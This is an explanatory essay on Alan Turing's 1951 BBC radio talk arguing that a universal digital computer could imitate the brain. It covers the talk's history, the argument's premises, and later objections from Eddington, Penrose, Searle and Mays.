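# Turing's 1951 BBC argument that a universal computer could imitate the brain

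## What did Turing argue on the BBC in May 1951?

*Can Digital Computers Think?* is a radio talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. In it, Turing defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". He argued from a property he called universality, which means that one digital computer, given the right programme, can do the work of any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine of roughly that kind, he reasoned, then a computer with enough storage and speed will behave like a brain once someone finds the programme for it.

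Turing (1912–1954) devised the universal computing machine on paper in 1936, while working on a problem in mathematical logic. During the Second World War he became the chief scientific figure in the British effort to read German Enigma messages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. After the war he designed a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for the National Physical Laboratory. By 1951 he was a lecturer at Manchester University, which had one of the few working computers in the world.

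### Five talks on the Third Programme

Turing's talk was one of five in the series "Automatic Calculating Machines", in which British computing pioneers described their work. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) lists Douglas Hartree on 5 May, Max Newman on 8 May, Turing on 15 May, Freddie Williams on 2 June and Maurice Wilkes on 5 June, which makes Turing the third speaker. Turing's mother, Sara, put him second in the chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012) of her biography of him, and so did the philosopher Jack Copeland in his introduction to the printed text of *Can Digital Computers Think?*. Jones is probably right, because Turing refers twice in the script to things Hartree has already told the listeners. Sara Turing left Hartree out of her list of the other speakers, which would explain the miscount.

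The Third Programme, which opened in September 1946, was the BBC's evening network for serious music, literature and talk. Its audience was tiny compared with those of the other two national networks. Jones cites an estimate of about 90,000 people for a single broadcast in 1949, and a share of roughly 1 per cent of BBC radio listeners in the early 1950s. Academics and artists were overrepresented, though a 1949 survey classed 35 per cent of the audience as working class. Experts usually gave scripted talks without an interviewer. Each of the five computing talks lasted about twenty minutes.

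The producer, Theophilus Stephen Gregory, was a former Methodist minister who had converted to Roman Catholicism and whose interests were philosophy and theology. Jones thinks Gregory is the main reason a network with no regular science output gave so much time to computers. The *Radio Times* billing, *Talk by A. M. Turing*, advertised a series on "the history and theory of thinking mechanisms", but most of the speakers would not have described their machines that way. Gregory seems not to have interfered with the content, though. Wilkes told Jones fifty years later that he had received no briefing, only requests to change how he pronounced certain words.

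Newspapers had been calling the new machines brains for some years. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, Jones (2016) cites the *Times* headlines "An Electronic Brain", from November 1946, and "The Mechanical Brain", which appeared twice in June 1949. Experts who spoke on the radio tended to downplay the comparison. Ten days before Turing's talk, Hartree told listeners that the machine carries out its instructions blindly and without thinking.

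Turing began with the same phrase and took the other side. Most scientists, he said, probably regarded it as "a mere newspaper stunt", but one mathematician had put the opposite view to him forcefully: people commonly deny that these machines are brains, "but you and I know that they are". (The script at first had "well known" before "mathematician". Jones noticed that someone had crossed the words out.)

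The BBC recorded all five talks on acetate discs before transmission, but none of the discs survives. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that there is no known recording of Turing's voice. The BBC's archive at Caversham keeps a transcript that BBC clerks typed from the disc. King's College, Cambridge holds Turing's own typescript, which the Turing Digital Archive's *Can digital computers think?* lists as eight sheets with handwritten annotations. The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018) recounts how a mathematician working on a Cambridge exhibition about codebreakers read the script aloud for a new recording because the original was lost.

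### What a universal machine is

Most machines do only one job, which is determined by how their parts are put together. Early electronic computers were still partly limited in this way. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing*, describe how operators of the British Colossus (1944) and the American ENIAC (1945) had to re-route cables by hand and set switches before starting a new task. The computers Turing discussed in 1951 kept their instructions in the same store as their numbers, so operators could change the task by changing the contents of the store, without rewiring the machine.

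Turing had explained how such a machine works a year earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He started from the human computer, a clerk who does sums on paper by following a book of fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. In a digital computer, the store replaces the paper and the rule book, an executive unit performs the individual operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control ensures that they happen in the right order.

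The instructions are also numbers. In Turing's illustration, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in position 4302". The final 17 is the code for that kind of addition. Other instructions are conditional, of the form "if position 4505 contains 0, go next to the instruction in position 6707; otherwise carry straight on". Conditional instructions let a machine repeat a loop until some condition holds, so a short list of instructions can run for a very long time. Programming a machine means putting a suitable list of instructions into its store.

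To see how a computer of this kind can stand in for a different machine, take the toy example in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A wheel clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, so it has three resting positions, q1, q2 and q3. Someone outside can stop it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is at q3 and stays dark otherwise. There is nothing more to know about the machine's behaviour than this:

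| Where the wheel is now | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position if the lever is off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position if the lever is on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | dark | dark | lit |

Suppose the wheel starts at q1, and the lever is off for two seconds, on for one, then off for two more. The wheel moves to q2 and then q3, stays there while the lever holds it, then moves to q1 and q2. The lamp is dark after the first second, lit after the second and third, and dark after the fourth and fifth.

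Now for the computer, which has no wheel and no lamp. One way to programme it is to copy the table into the store as nine numbers. Positions 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 2, 3 and 1 (the row for the lever off). Positions 11, 12 and 13 hold 1, 2 and 3 (the row for the lever on). Positions 21, 22 and 23 hold 0, 0 and 1 (the lamp, with 1 for lit). The computer also keeps a number S for the place where the wheel would be, and receives a number L for the lever, 0 for off and 1 for on. Then it repeats the following loop:

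1. Read L.
2. Find the number in store position 10 × L + S, and make that the new S.
3. Print the number in store position 20 + S.
4. Go back to the beginning.

The computer starts with S = 1 and receives the same lever settings (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). In the first second it reads 2 from position 1, then prints the 0 from position 22. In the next second it reads 3 from position 2 and prints the 1 from position 23. In the third second the lever is on, so it reads 3 from position 13 and prints 1 again. It prints 0 in each of the last two seconds. The full printout is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, which matches the lamp's behaviour exactly.

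This is all that Turing meant by imitation. The computer calculates what the other machine would do in given circumstances, and then produces the same output. To imitate another three-position device with a two-way lever and a lamp, one would leave the four instructions as they are and change only the nine numbers. For a bigger device one needs a bigger table, and so more store. Turing called a computer universal because the same trick works for every "discrete state machine", that is, every machine that moves in jumps between a finite number of definite positions. (Strictly speaking there are no such machines, he conceded, since everything really moves continuously, but for a light switch or a computer one can forget about the positions in between.)

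The wheel is a misleadingly small example. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity by the logarithm to base two of the number of states it can be in. This is about 1.6 for the wheel, which has three states. For the Manchester computer it was about 165,000, which means 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states. Nobody could write out a table with a column for each of them. A programme that imitates a large machine therefore has to work out the next state from a compact set of rules, and the programmer has to know those rules. Finding them is trivial for the wheel, but it turns out to be most of the problem in imitating a brain.

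### The argument

On the radio Turing left out the wheel, the tables and the 1936 paper. He told his listeners that a digital computer cannot replace a bulldozer, a steam-engine or a telescope, but that it "will replace any rival design of calculating machine". By a calculating machine he meant anything into which one can feed data and which later prints out results. From there he reached the brain in a few sentences. With the conditions he added afterwards put back in their places, the argument runs:

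1. A digital computer with enough storage and speed, and with a suitable programme, can replace any rival calculating machine. It works out what that machine would do and prints the same answers.
2. A real brain is a machine of that sort, so that its behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation".
3. Some digital computer has enough storage and speed to do the calculation for a brain, and someone has supplied the programme.
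4. So that computer will behave like a brain.

Step 1 rests on mathematics that Turing had done, at least for machines that follow a finite set of exact rules. Step 3 depends partly on engineering, and Turing guessed that it would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer.

Turing did not assert step 2. He introduced it as a condition, with the words "If it is accepted that real brains", and his conclusion depends on accepting it. He gave no proof that the brain is a machine and no evidence from physiology. He said that people could reasonably challenge his assumptions, and he named the physicist Sir Arthur Eddington, whose view of quantum mechanics would rule out predicting the brain's behaviour by calculation. So a listener who held that the brain is not a machine, or is a machine whose workings no calculation can follow, could accept everything Turing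 said about universality and still reject his conclusion.

Turing also gave a shorter version of the argument, which sounds bolder but assumes less. He said that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then any digital computer does. This leaves open whether human brains are machines. It means only that no other design of calculating machine could have a better claim to be a brain, because a computer could imitate that design too. Turing attached reservations to the word "any". On this view, a 1951 computer with a small store and a payroll programme was not a brain, but it needed more storage, perhaps more speed, and a suitable programme rather than some special kind of part.

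Turing's wording differs slightly between the two versions. He said that a computer imitating a machine which is a brain "will also be a brain", but that one imitating a human brain "will behave like a brain". He did not say whether behaving like a brain amounts to being one, and much of the later dispute about machine thinking is over that question.

Turing thought one consequence of his argument would probably puzzle people: imitating more complicated brains requires larger computers but not more complicated ones, since the extra complication goes into the programme. He compared two men writing their autobiographies, one of whom has had an eventful life. That man needs more paper and has to take more trouble over what to say. Getting paper is only a technical or financial problem, unless he is on a desert island. Knowing what to say is more serious, especially if the book is about something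 he knows nothing of, such as family life on Mars. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain in 1951 was something like trying to write that treatise on the desert island, because there was not enough paper and nobody knew what to write.

Turing quoted the remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, that the Engine has no pretensions to originate anything and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. He accepted this as a description of how people actually used computers, and expected it to stay true of most computing for many years. A mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance, as one plans a military operation, and preferred to have as little doubt as possible about what would happen. Turing disagreed with the remark as a description of how computers "could be used". He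 thought the best criticism of the phrase "electronic brain" was that nobody yet knew how to write the necessary programme. He fully agreed with that criticism, but was personally inclined to believe that someone would find the programme.

Turing spent the rest of the talk on free will and originality, and then on the dislike many people feel for the idea that a computer could imitate the brain. He remarked there that even machines under our control would leave our species "greatly humbled".

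### How listeners took it

Jones found only one review of any of the five talks, Martin Armstrong's review of Turing's in the BBC's weekly *The Listener* on 24 May. Armstrong described wanting to put up his hand every few minutes like a schoolboy and ask what the speaker meant. He also disliked the idea of a thinking machine, because he thought it rested on a misuse of words and not because he feared it. Jones has some sympathy with him, since this was the densest talk of the series and listeners had one chance to follow it. Sara Turing recalled a general agreement that her son had put his case very clearly. She heard the broadcast at his house, but he refused to listen with her and only "plucked up courage" for the repeat in July.

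The most important listener was probably Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow who programmed in his spare time. He wrote to Turing the same evening. Bodleian Libraries' *Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing, 1951* records that he kept a copy, dated 15 May, and that the letter covers thinking machines in general, what the Manchester computer might do in that direction, and changes to a draughts-playing programme he had written for the ACE. Jones writes that the letter ran to four pages, and that Strachey called the talk "most stimulating" and suspected it was provocative to many people. He wrote most about a remark Turing made almost in passing, that programming a machine to think should be closely related to teaching.

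By the end of the year Strachey had a post at the National Research Development Corporation. The correspondence about his appointment, in Bodleian Libraries' *Technical Officer, National Research Development Corporation*, includes admiring remarks from Newman and Lord Halsbury about his programmes for the Manchester computer, one of which played "God Save the King". In the 1960s he founded the Programming Research Group at Oxford. Jones is careful not to credit the broadcast with all of this, and the draughts programme supports his caution, since Strachey had written it before he heard the broadcast.

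## Is the brain a machine that a computer can imitate?

Turing stated his assumptions in the broadcast. One was that a brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer, which he thought needed little defence, since he was talking about "mechanical analogues of brains, rather than of feet or jaws". Another was the predictability premise, that someone could in principle calculate what a brain will do. The rest were that the computer has enough storage, enough speed and a suitable programme. Most of the later argument has been about the predictability premise, because engineers can build bigger and faster computers but can do nothing about that premise if it is false.

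### Eddington's objection

Turing admitted that nobody knew how to calculate what a brain will do, and that the Cambridge astronomer Eddington had argued it was impossible even in theory. In the older physics, someone who knew the position and velocity of every particle could calculate the whole future. In quantum mechanics, the indeterminacy principle limits how exactly anyone can know both at once, and the theory gives only the probability of each measurement result. If a nerve cell sometimes fires because of a chance quantum event, no calculation can predict for certain what the brain will do next.

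Turing had known this line of thought since his youth. In about 1932 he wrote to the mother of a dead schoolfriend that physicists could no longer know the exact state of atoms and electrons. In the same letter, which Cooper (2012) quotes in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, he suggested that the will acts on atoms in the brain. Turing's 1950 paper in *Mind* does not mention quantum mechanics. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, therefore treats the Eddington sentence as important. He calls it the only one in Turing's work that points towards a physical process that Turing machines might be unable to reproduce.

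The objection works against the claim that a computer could forecast a brain's behaviour, but Turing concluded only that the computer "will behave like a brain", which may not require a forecast. Nobody can predict the next throw of a die, but a second die imitates the first so well that no one could tell from a list of throws which die had produced it.

Turing had argued similarly in 1950, in reply to a different objection. The objection was that the nervous system is continuous, and a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell can make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. A digital computer has to round its numbers, so its calculation would soon drift away from the brain it was copying. Turing accepted this, and gave the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts. A digital computer could not predict exactly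 the analyser's answer to a problem. But if someone asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

The same reply works against Eddington if the computer can calculate the right probabilities. In standard quantum theory it can, at least in principle, and a random element can then pick one of the possible results. Later in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, while discussing free will, Turing suggested making a machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He thought a machine that merely looked random to outsiders would do as well. It is odd that he did not offer a random element as an answer to Eddington, because it means that the predictability premise, as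 he worded it, is stronger than his conclusion needs.

The reply is limited, because a computer with the right probabilities would behave like a brain of a certain kind but could not predict what one particular person will say next Tuesday. It also assumes that standard quantum theory is complete. Hodges points out, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Turing, that physicists still have no agreed account of when or how a measurement produces one definite result. If some undiscovered law governs that step, and no computer can calculate the law's consequences, then adding randomness to a computer will not be enough to imitate the brain.

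### What universality does not prove

A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, following a finite table of rules. In 1936 Turing proved that a single such machine can do the work of any other. This does not prove that a computer can imitate the brain, because the theorem applies to the brain only if the brain can do nothing that a Turing machine cannot, which is the point in dispute.

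The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, does not fill the gap, though people often use it to try. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any method a person can follow by rote. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland defines such a method as one that has a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper, and calls for no insight or ingenuity. The thesis therefore implies nothing about brains, or about machines that can do things no person could do by rote with a pencil.

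| Claim | What it amounts to | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One Turing machine can do the work of any other | Turing proved it in 1936 |
| Church-Turing thesis | A Turing machine can carry out any method that a person can follow by rote | Logicians generally accept it |
| Predictability premise | A calculation could, in principle, predict what a brain will do | Open |

There are well-defined tasks that no Turing machine can do. The best known is to work out, for any programme and any input, whether the programme will eventually stop. Suppose that a programme H could do this. Then someone could write another programme, D, which reads the text of a programme and uses H to find out whether that programme would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If D receives its own text, it runs for ever if it stops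 and stops if it runs for ever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing imagined adding to a Turing machine an "oracle" that supplies answers of this sort by means he left unspecified. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, argues that the brain could, as far as logic goes, be a machine with an oracle. Such a brain would follow exact laws, yet no digital computer could imitate it. Copeland uses the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for the belief that the Church-Turing thesis, or any theorem of Turing's or Church's, rules this out. He attributes the fallacy to the philosophers John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland, among others.

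Copeland is right about the logic, but there is a serious physical difficulty. In *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing* (2007), Hodges considers proposals to get uncomputable behaviour from a physical quantity whose exact value is an uncomputable number. Such a number has infinitely many digits, and any finite string of them is computable, so a brain would have to use all of them. In any real object, tiny disturbances swamp all but the first few digits (Hodges's example is gravitational waves from a collision in a faraway galaxy). This doesn't prove the predictability premise, but it makes one way it could fail look very unlikely.

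### Gödel's theorem and human mistakes

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks he can show that the brain does something uncomputable. He starts from the theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In any consistent logical system powerful enough to include arithmetic, there are statements that nobody can prove or disprove within the system. Penrose's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that mathematicians discover truths by following some exact procedure, A, and that they can know A to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood.
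2. Gödel's method then produces a statement that A cannot prove, but which is true if A is sound.
3. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can see that this statement is true.
4. They have therefore established something that A cannot, so A was not the whole of their method after all.

Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation. Since mathematicians understand things with their brains, he argues, the physics of the brain must include an uncomputable process, which he looks for in quantum measurement.

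Turing's 1951 talk does not mention Gödel, although Hodges (2000), in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, writes that it does. Turing had already dealt with an earlier form of the argument that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people. In a 1947 lecture, which Hodges quotes, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He argued that human mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, so it is fair to let machines make them too. Gödel's theorem puts no limit on a machine that sometimes gets things wrong. In 1950 Turing added that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also observed that a person who catches one machine out has beaten only that machine, and another may be cleverer.

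Penrose replies that human error is irrelevant because, as a Platonist, he believes mathematical truths exist independently of the people who find them. But the argument still depends on the word "know" in its first step. A brain might avoid the contradiction by following a procedure that is slightly unsound, as Turing supposed, or one that is sound but far too complicated for anyone to check. Copeland adds that if the argument works at all, it works equally well against machines with oracles, then against machines with stronger oracles, and so on without end. Penrose acknowledges this and finds it alarming. He suggests that human understanding may not correspond to any oracle machine, but he says little about what it would be instead. Because the argument rules out so many kinds of mechanism, it probably has a faulty premise.

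### What Turing himself believed

Turing's biographers and interpreters disagree about whether he accepted the predictability premise. Hodges thinks he came to accept it after changing his mind. In his 1938 thesis, Turing allowed that mathematicians have an intuition that goes beyond any fixed set of rules. During the war he saw mechanical methods replace expert guesswork in codebreaking, and Hodges believes this persuaded him that computable processes were enough for everything the mind does. On this reading, the Eddington sentence of 1951 expresses a late doubt. By 1953 Turing was working on his own version of quantum mechanics, though he admitted in a letter to Robin Gandy, his friend and student, that it was not working out.

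Turing was worried about measurement in particular. Standard theory implies that if someone measures a system many times a second, the chance of finding it unchanged a second later approaches certainty as the measurements become more frequent. Continual observation would therefore stop the system from changing. Hodges suspects that Turing wanted a theory in which measurement was predictable, which would have closed the gap in his argument about the brain. Hodges presents this as a guess, based on one sentence in a radio talk and some letters.

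Copeland holds that Turing left room for uncomputable processes. He notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the texts contain no evidence that Turing thought a Turing machine could do whatever any machine can do. Copeland has also linked the Eddington remark to the oracles of 1938. Hodges objects that Turing wrote of the oracle that "it cannot be a machine", and that he left oracles out when he surveyed the kinds of machine in 1948. Hodges seems to have the stronger case about oracles, since the radio script contains nothing like them. Copeland's more modest point still holds, because Turing introduced the premise with an "if".

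Daylight (2023), in *True Turing*, goes much further. He thinks Turing was an idealist in the tradition of Eddington, who believed that mathematical symbols could never capture the whole of reality. He cites as evidence the "choice machines" in the 1936 paper, which stop and wait for an outside operator to decide, and a 1948 report in which Turing proposed machines that would learn through interference from a teacher and through random choices. But a computer that uses outside input and random choices is still a computer, and Turing planned to run his learning machines as ordinary programmes. Daylight also relies on the 1948 report to describe Turing programming the ACE to learn in this way, but even the pilot version of the ACE did not run until 1950. He promises a more detailed study, but for now his is the least well supported of these readings.

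### Storage, speed and the programme

Even if the predictability premise is true, the imitation needs a large enough computer. Turing told his listeners that it would probably have to be "at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer". We can check this against figures he published in 1950. His measure of storage capacity equals the number of binary digits (0s and 1s) that a machine can hold. The table also includes his estimate for the imitation test, a typed examination in which a judge guesses whether a person or a machine is answering.

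| | Binary digits | Multiple of the Manchester computer |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer, 1950 | 165,000 | 1 |
| "A hundred times", 1951 | 16.5 million | 100 |
| Imitation test, 1950 | 1 billion | about 6,000 |
| Human brain, lowest estimate in 1950 | 10 billion | about 60,000 |
| Human brain, highest estimate in 1950 | 1,000 trillion | about 6 billion |

The minimum storage that Turing gave on the radio is about a sixtieth of what he had thought necessary for the imitation test a year earlier, and a six-hundredth of the lowest figure for the brain. Because he said "at least", the figures don't strictly contradict each other. He may also have had a different machine in mind, since *Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) records that Manchester installed a new computer in 1951. But that machine would have needed a store of ten million digits for "a hundred times" to reach a billion.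 He was more likely giving a radio audience a cautious round number.

Computers today can store any of these amounts. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, a small part of a phone's memory, and even the highest estimate for the brain is 125 terabytes. The main uncertainty is which details of a brain an imitation has to include. If it had to track individual molecules, Turing's figures would be far too low.

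Turing worried less about speed. In 1950 he reckoned that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells do, and he called this a "margin of safety". The margin was smaller than it sounds, because a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while a computer of that period did one thing after another. Being a thousand times faster would let it stand in for only about a thousand cells. However, Turing believed that only a very small fraction of the brain's storage was involved in the higher kinds of thinking.

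The clicking wheel shows why imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer and a longer programme, but not a more complicated computer. If the wheel had three thousand positions instead of three, its table would fill six thousand places for the moves and three thousand for the lamp. The computer would still run the same four instructions, with wider spacing between the rows of the table. Similarly, the man with the eventful life in Turing's comparison does not need a bigger alphabet.

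Turing considered writing the programme the hardest part. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day of the year, they would produce a little over a billion digits. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a programme for a child's mind and then educating it.

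Another way to imitate a brain is to study a real one and copy it. Copeland and Proudfoot list four large research efforts, in Europe, Japan, China and the United States, that aim at a detailed mathematical model of the whole human brain. They were replying to a 2017 claim by Thwaites and colleagues that Turing thought this approach hopeless. The claim rests on a small programme that Turing described in 1950. It used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one, and suggested that even a thousand years would not be enough.

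Turing's point, as Copeland and Proudfoot show, was that if scientists fail to find the laws by which a brain works, that does not prove there are none. His programme followed exact rules that he had written himself, yet an outsider might search for centuries without finding them. A model that behaved like a real brain would be good evidence for the predictability premise, but one that failed might just have left something out. Neuroscientists also have better prospects than Turing's outsider, who could only send in numbers and read the replies, because they can examine the brain's cells and the connections between them.

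## Would a machine that behaves like a brain be thinking?

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing moved between two conclusions, that the computer "will behave like a brain" and that it "will also be a brain". Later in the talk he offered "to think" as a shorter way of saying "to imitate a brain", though he said this put the matter "less accurately". Jones reads this as a rough definition of thinking, which Turing had avoided giving in *Mind* the year before. But the words "less accurately" suggest that Turing knew the two phrases differed in meaning. Universality guarantees only that the computer will print the same answers as the brain, so it doesn't show that imitating a brain is thinking.

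### The missing premise

To get from imitating to thinking, the argument needs a third step that Turing never stated:

1. A computer gives the same answers as a brain in the same circumstances.
2. The brain thinks.
3. Anything that gives the same answers as a thinking thing is itself thinking.
4. So the computer thinks.

As it stands, step 3 is probably false. The computer that imitated the clicking wheel used nine numbers and kept track of where the wheel would be. It could instead store the correct lamp reading for each of the 62 possible runs of lever settings up to five seconds long (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), and look up the run it had received. For five seconds its printout would match the wheel's exactly, though it kept no record of the wheel's position.

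In 1956 the American computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made the same point about conversation. A machine with a big enough dictionary of ready-made replies could fool any judge for a fixed length of time, and few people would say that it was thinking. Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, answers that nobody could build such a machine. He is surely right, because a judge who types only fifty words from a vocabulary of a thousand has 10<sup>150</sup> possible messages, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Copeland adds that Turing offered the imitation test as a criterion of thinking, not a definition, so the test only has to work for machines that can exist.

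The test can therefore still serve as practical evidence. But the problem with the dictionary seems to be how it arrives at its answers, so a more careful version of step 3 would require the computer to go through the same internal steps as the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers holds a view of this kind, that the right computational structure is enough for a mind, whatever the machine is made of.

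Turing may not have thought that behaving like a brain was enough for a machine to think. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, points to a 1948 report in which he called intelligence an "emotional" concept and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. She compares this with a theory of colour in which a thing is red only if it looks red to normal observers. On her reading, Turing thought that the brain was a computing machine, but that no internal process could amount to thinking without the right response from an observer. She also cites his 1952 remark that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work". This is weaker evidence, because Turing could have been describing a common reaction without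 endorsing it.

### A misuse of words?

Martin Armstrong made a more basic complaint in *The Listener*, about a misuse of words. To say that a machine thinks, he wrote, is by implication "to define thought as a mechanical process". Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, began *Can Machines Think?* (1952), his reply to Turing's *Mind* paper, in a similar way. He looked up "machine" in the Oxford English Dictionary and found it contrasted with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". On that definition, a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms.

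Dictionaries record how people have spoken, though. When Turing wrote about a "computer" in 1936 he meant a person, and anyone who said then that computers contain valves would have misused the word. Turing thought it absurd to settle the matter by surveying usage, and he expected that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them. Mays answered that this would prove nothing if the meaning of "thinking" had changed by then, which seems fair.

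Mays had a better objection, that a machine might copy our outward activities without duplicating anything that goes on inside us. If it said it had toothache, we would suspect that a gramophone record was playing. "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it", he wrote. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page has not exercised judgement. A machine might solve intelligence-test puzzles faster than a child, but Mays thought nobody would seriously call it intelligent.

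Turing had already answered a similar objection from Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon who wanted a machine to write sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing argued that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Mays rejected the comparison, saying that we are directly aware of our own minds and can still know other people's indirectly. But he has to explain why a machine's behaviour is not indirect evidence too. He could say that other people have brains like ours and machines do not. That reply works against the dictionary machine, but much less well against a computer that goes through the same steps as a brain.

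In a 1956 broadcast, Mays tried to find a difference in how machines and people learn. Human learners sometimes stop making mistakes suddenly, as if they had gained an insight, while the learning machines of the time improved gradually. Jones objects that much human learning is gradual too, such as memorising the genders of French nouns. In any case, an observer can measure a sudden improvement, so a good enough imitation of a brain would have to include it.

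### Calculation or digestion?

The American philosopher John Searle accepts that computers can imitate brains but denies that this gives them minds. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he writes that a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He thinks this follows trivially from Church's thesis, an inference Copeland calls a fallacy. His argument against machine understanding is the Chinese room, published in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to return answers that a Chinese speaker would find fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a programme, Searle concludes that running a programme is not enough for understanding.

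Mays had made a similar argument thirty years earlier. He wrote that the output of a logical machine is "a meaningless array of marks" until somebody interprets it, and that such machines therefore think only "by proxy".

One common reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only part of a system. Nobody expects a single nerve cell to understand Chinese, and perhaps the whole system of man, rules and paper understands it even though the man does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics say that he would then unknowingly contain a system that understands Chinese. The dispute seems hard to settle because each side relies on an intuition about a case that nobody has ever met.

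Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, make a more useful reply by objecting to the comparison with the weather. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer that imitates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 prints 12 and really has added them, because imitating a calculation means carrying it out. In his talk, Turing distinguished calculating machines from bulldozers in the same way.

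Is thinking more like calculating or more like digestion? Mays mentions Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck, which ate food and appeared to digest and excrete it. The duck was a fraud, because Vaucanson had loaded the droppings in advance. But even a computer model of digestion that got every chemical reaction right would not feed anybody, because the body needs actual sugar from its gut and the model would produce only a description of it. The body mostly needs its brain to send signals to muscles and glands, and anything that sent the right signals at the right moments could do that part of the job.

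Proving a theorem seems to be like calculating, since a machine's correct proof is a proof and not a simulation of one. Toothache is much less clear, because nobody has shown that pain consists only of passing signals. The functionalist reply is therefore strong for reasoning and weaker for feeling, and the word "thinking" ordinarily covers some of each. Mays thought reasoning and feeling could not be separated.

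Searle also argues that nothing is a computer in itself, because computing depends on somebody treating physical states as symbols. This would undercut the functionalists altogether. He claims that, under some description, the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar. He admits that a tighter definition of computing, such as one that requires each state of the programme to cause the next, would probably exclude the wall, but he thinks an observer would still have to assign the symbols. However, the imitation wheel would have printed something different if the lever had been in a different position, whether or not anyone was interpreting it, and nothing similar is true of the wall.

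Researchers still disagree about whether such a machine could feel. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. He pointed out that one can separate a computer's programme from its circuits, but a brain has no clean division between what it does and what it is. The same year, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including Chalmers, proposed in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that researchers check AI systems for features that scientific theories link to consciousness, including theories on which the right computation is sufficient. If Seth is right, a system could have all these computational features and feel nothing. Questioning the machine wouldn't help to decide between these views, because a perfect imitation of a person would describe a toothache whether or not it felt one.

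### Free will and the "mere sham"

Turing raised a related difficulty on the radio. He said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined". He saw two ways to resolve this. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, in which case the computer lacks nothing that we have. Or we may really have free will, but nothing in our behaviour reveals it. In that case, a machine could imitate a man perfectly and still lack something the man has, and Turing said we would have to regard it as "a mere sham".

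Turing did not know how anyone could decide between the two possibilities. Either way, he said, the machine must appear to have free will, which a random element could achieve. His uncertainty is a bigger concession than it looks, because if the second possibility is even coherent, then behaving like a brain doesn't guarantee having everything a brain has, and step 3 is not a truth of logic. If that possibility were true, we also couldn't tell by observation whether other people are free.

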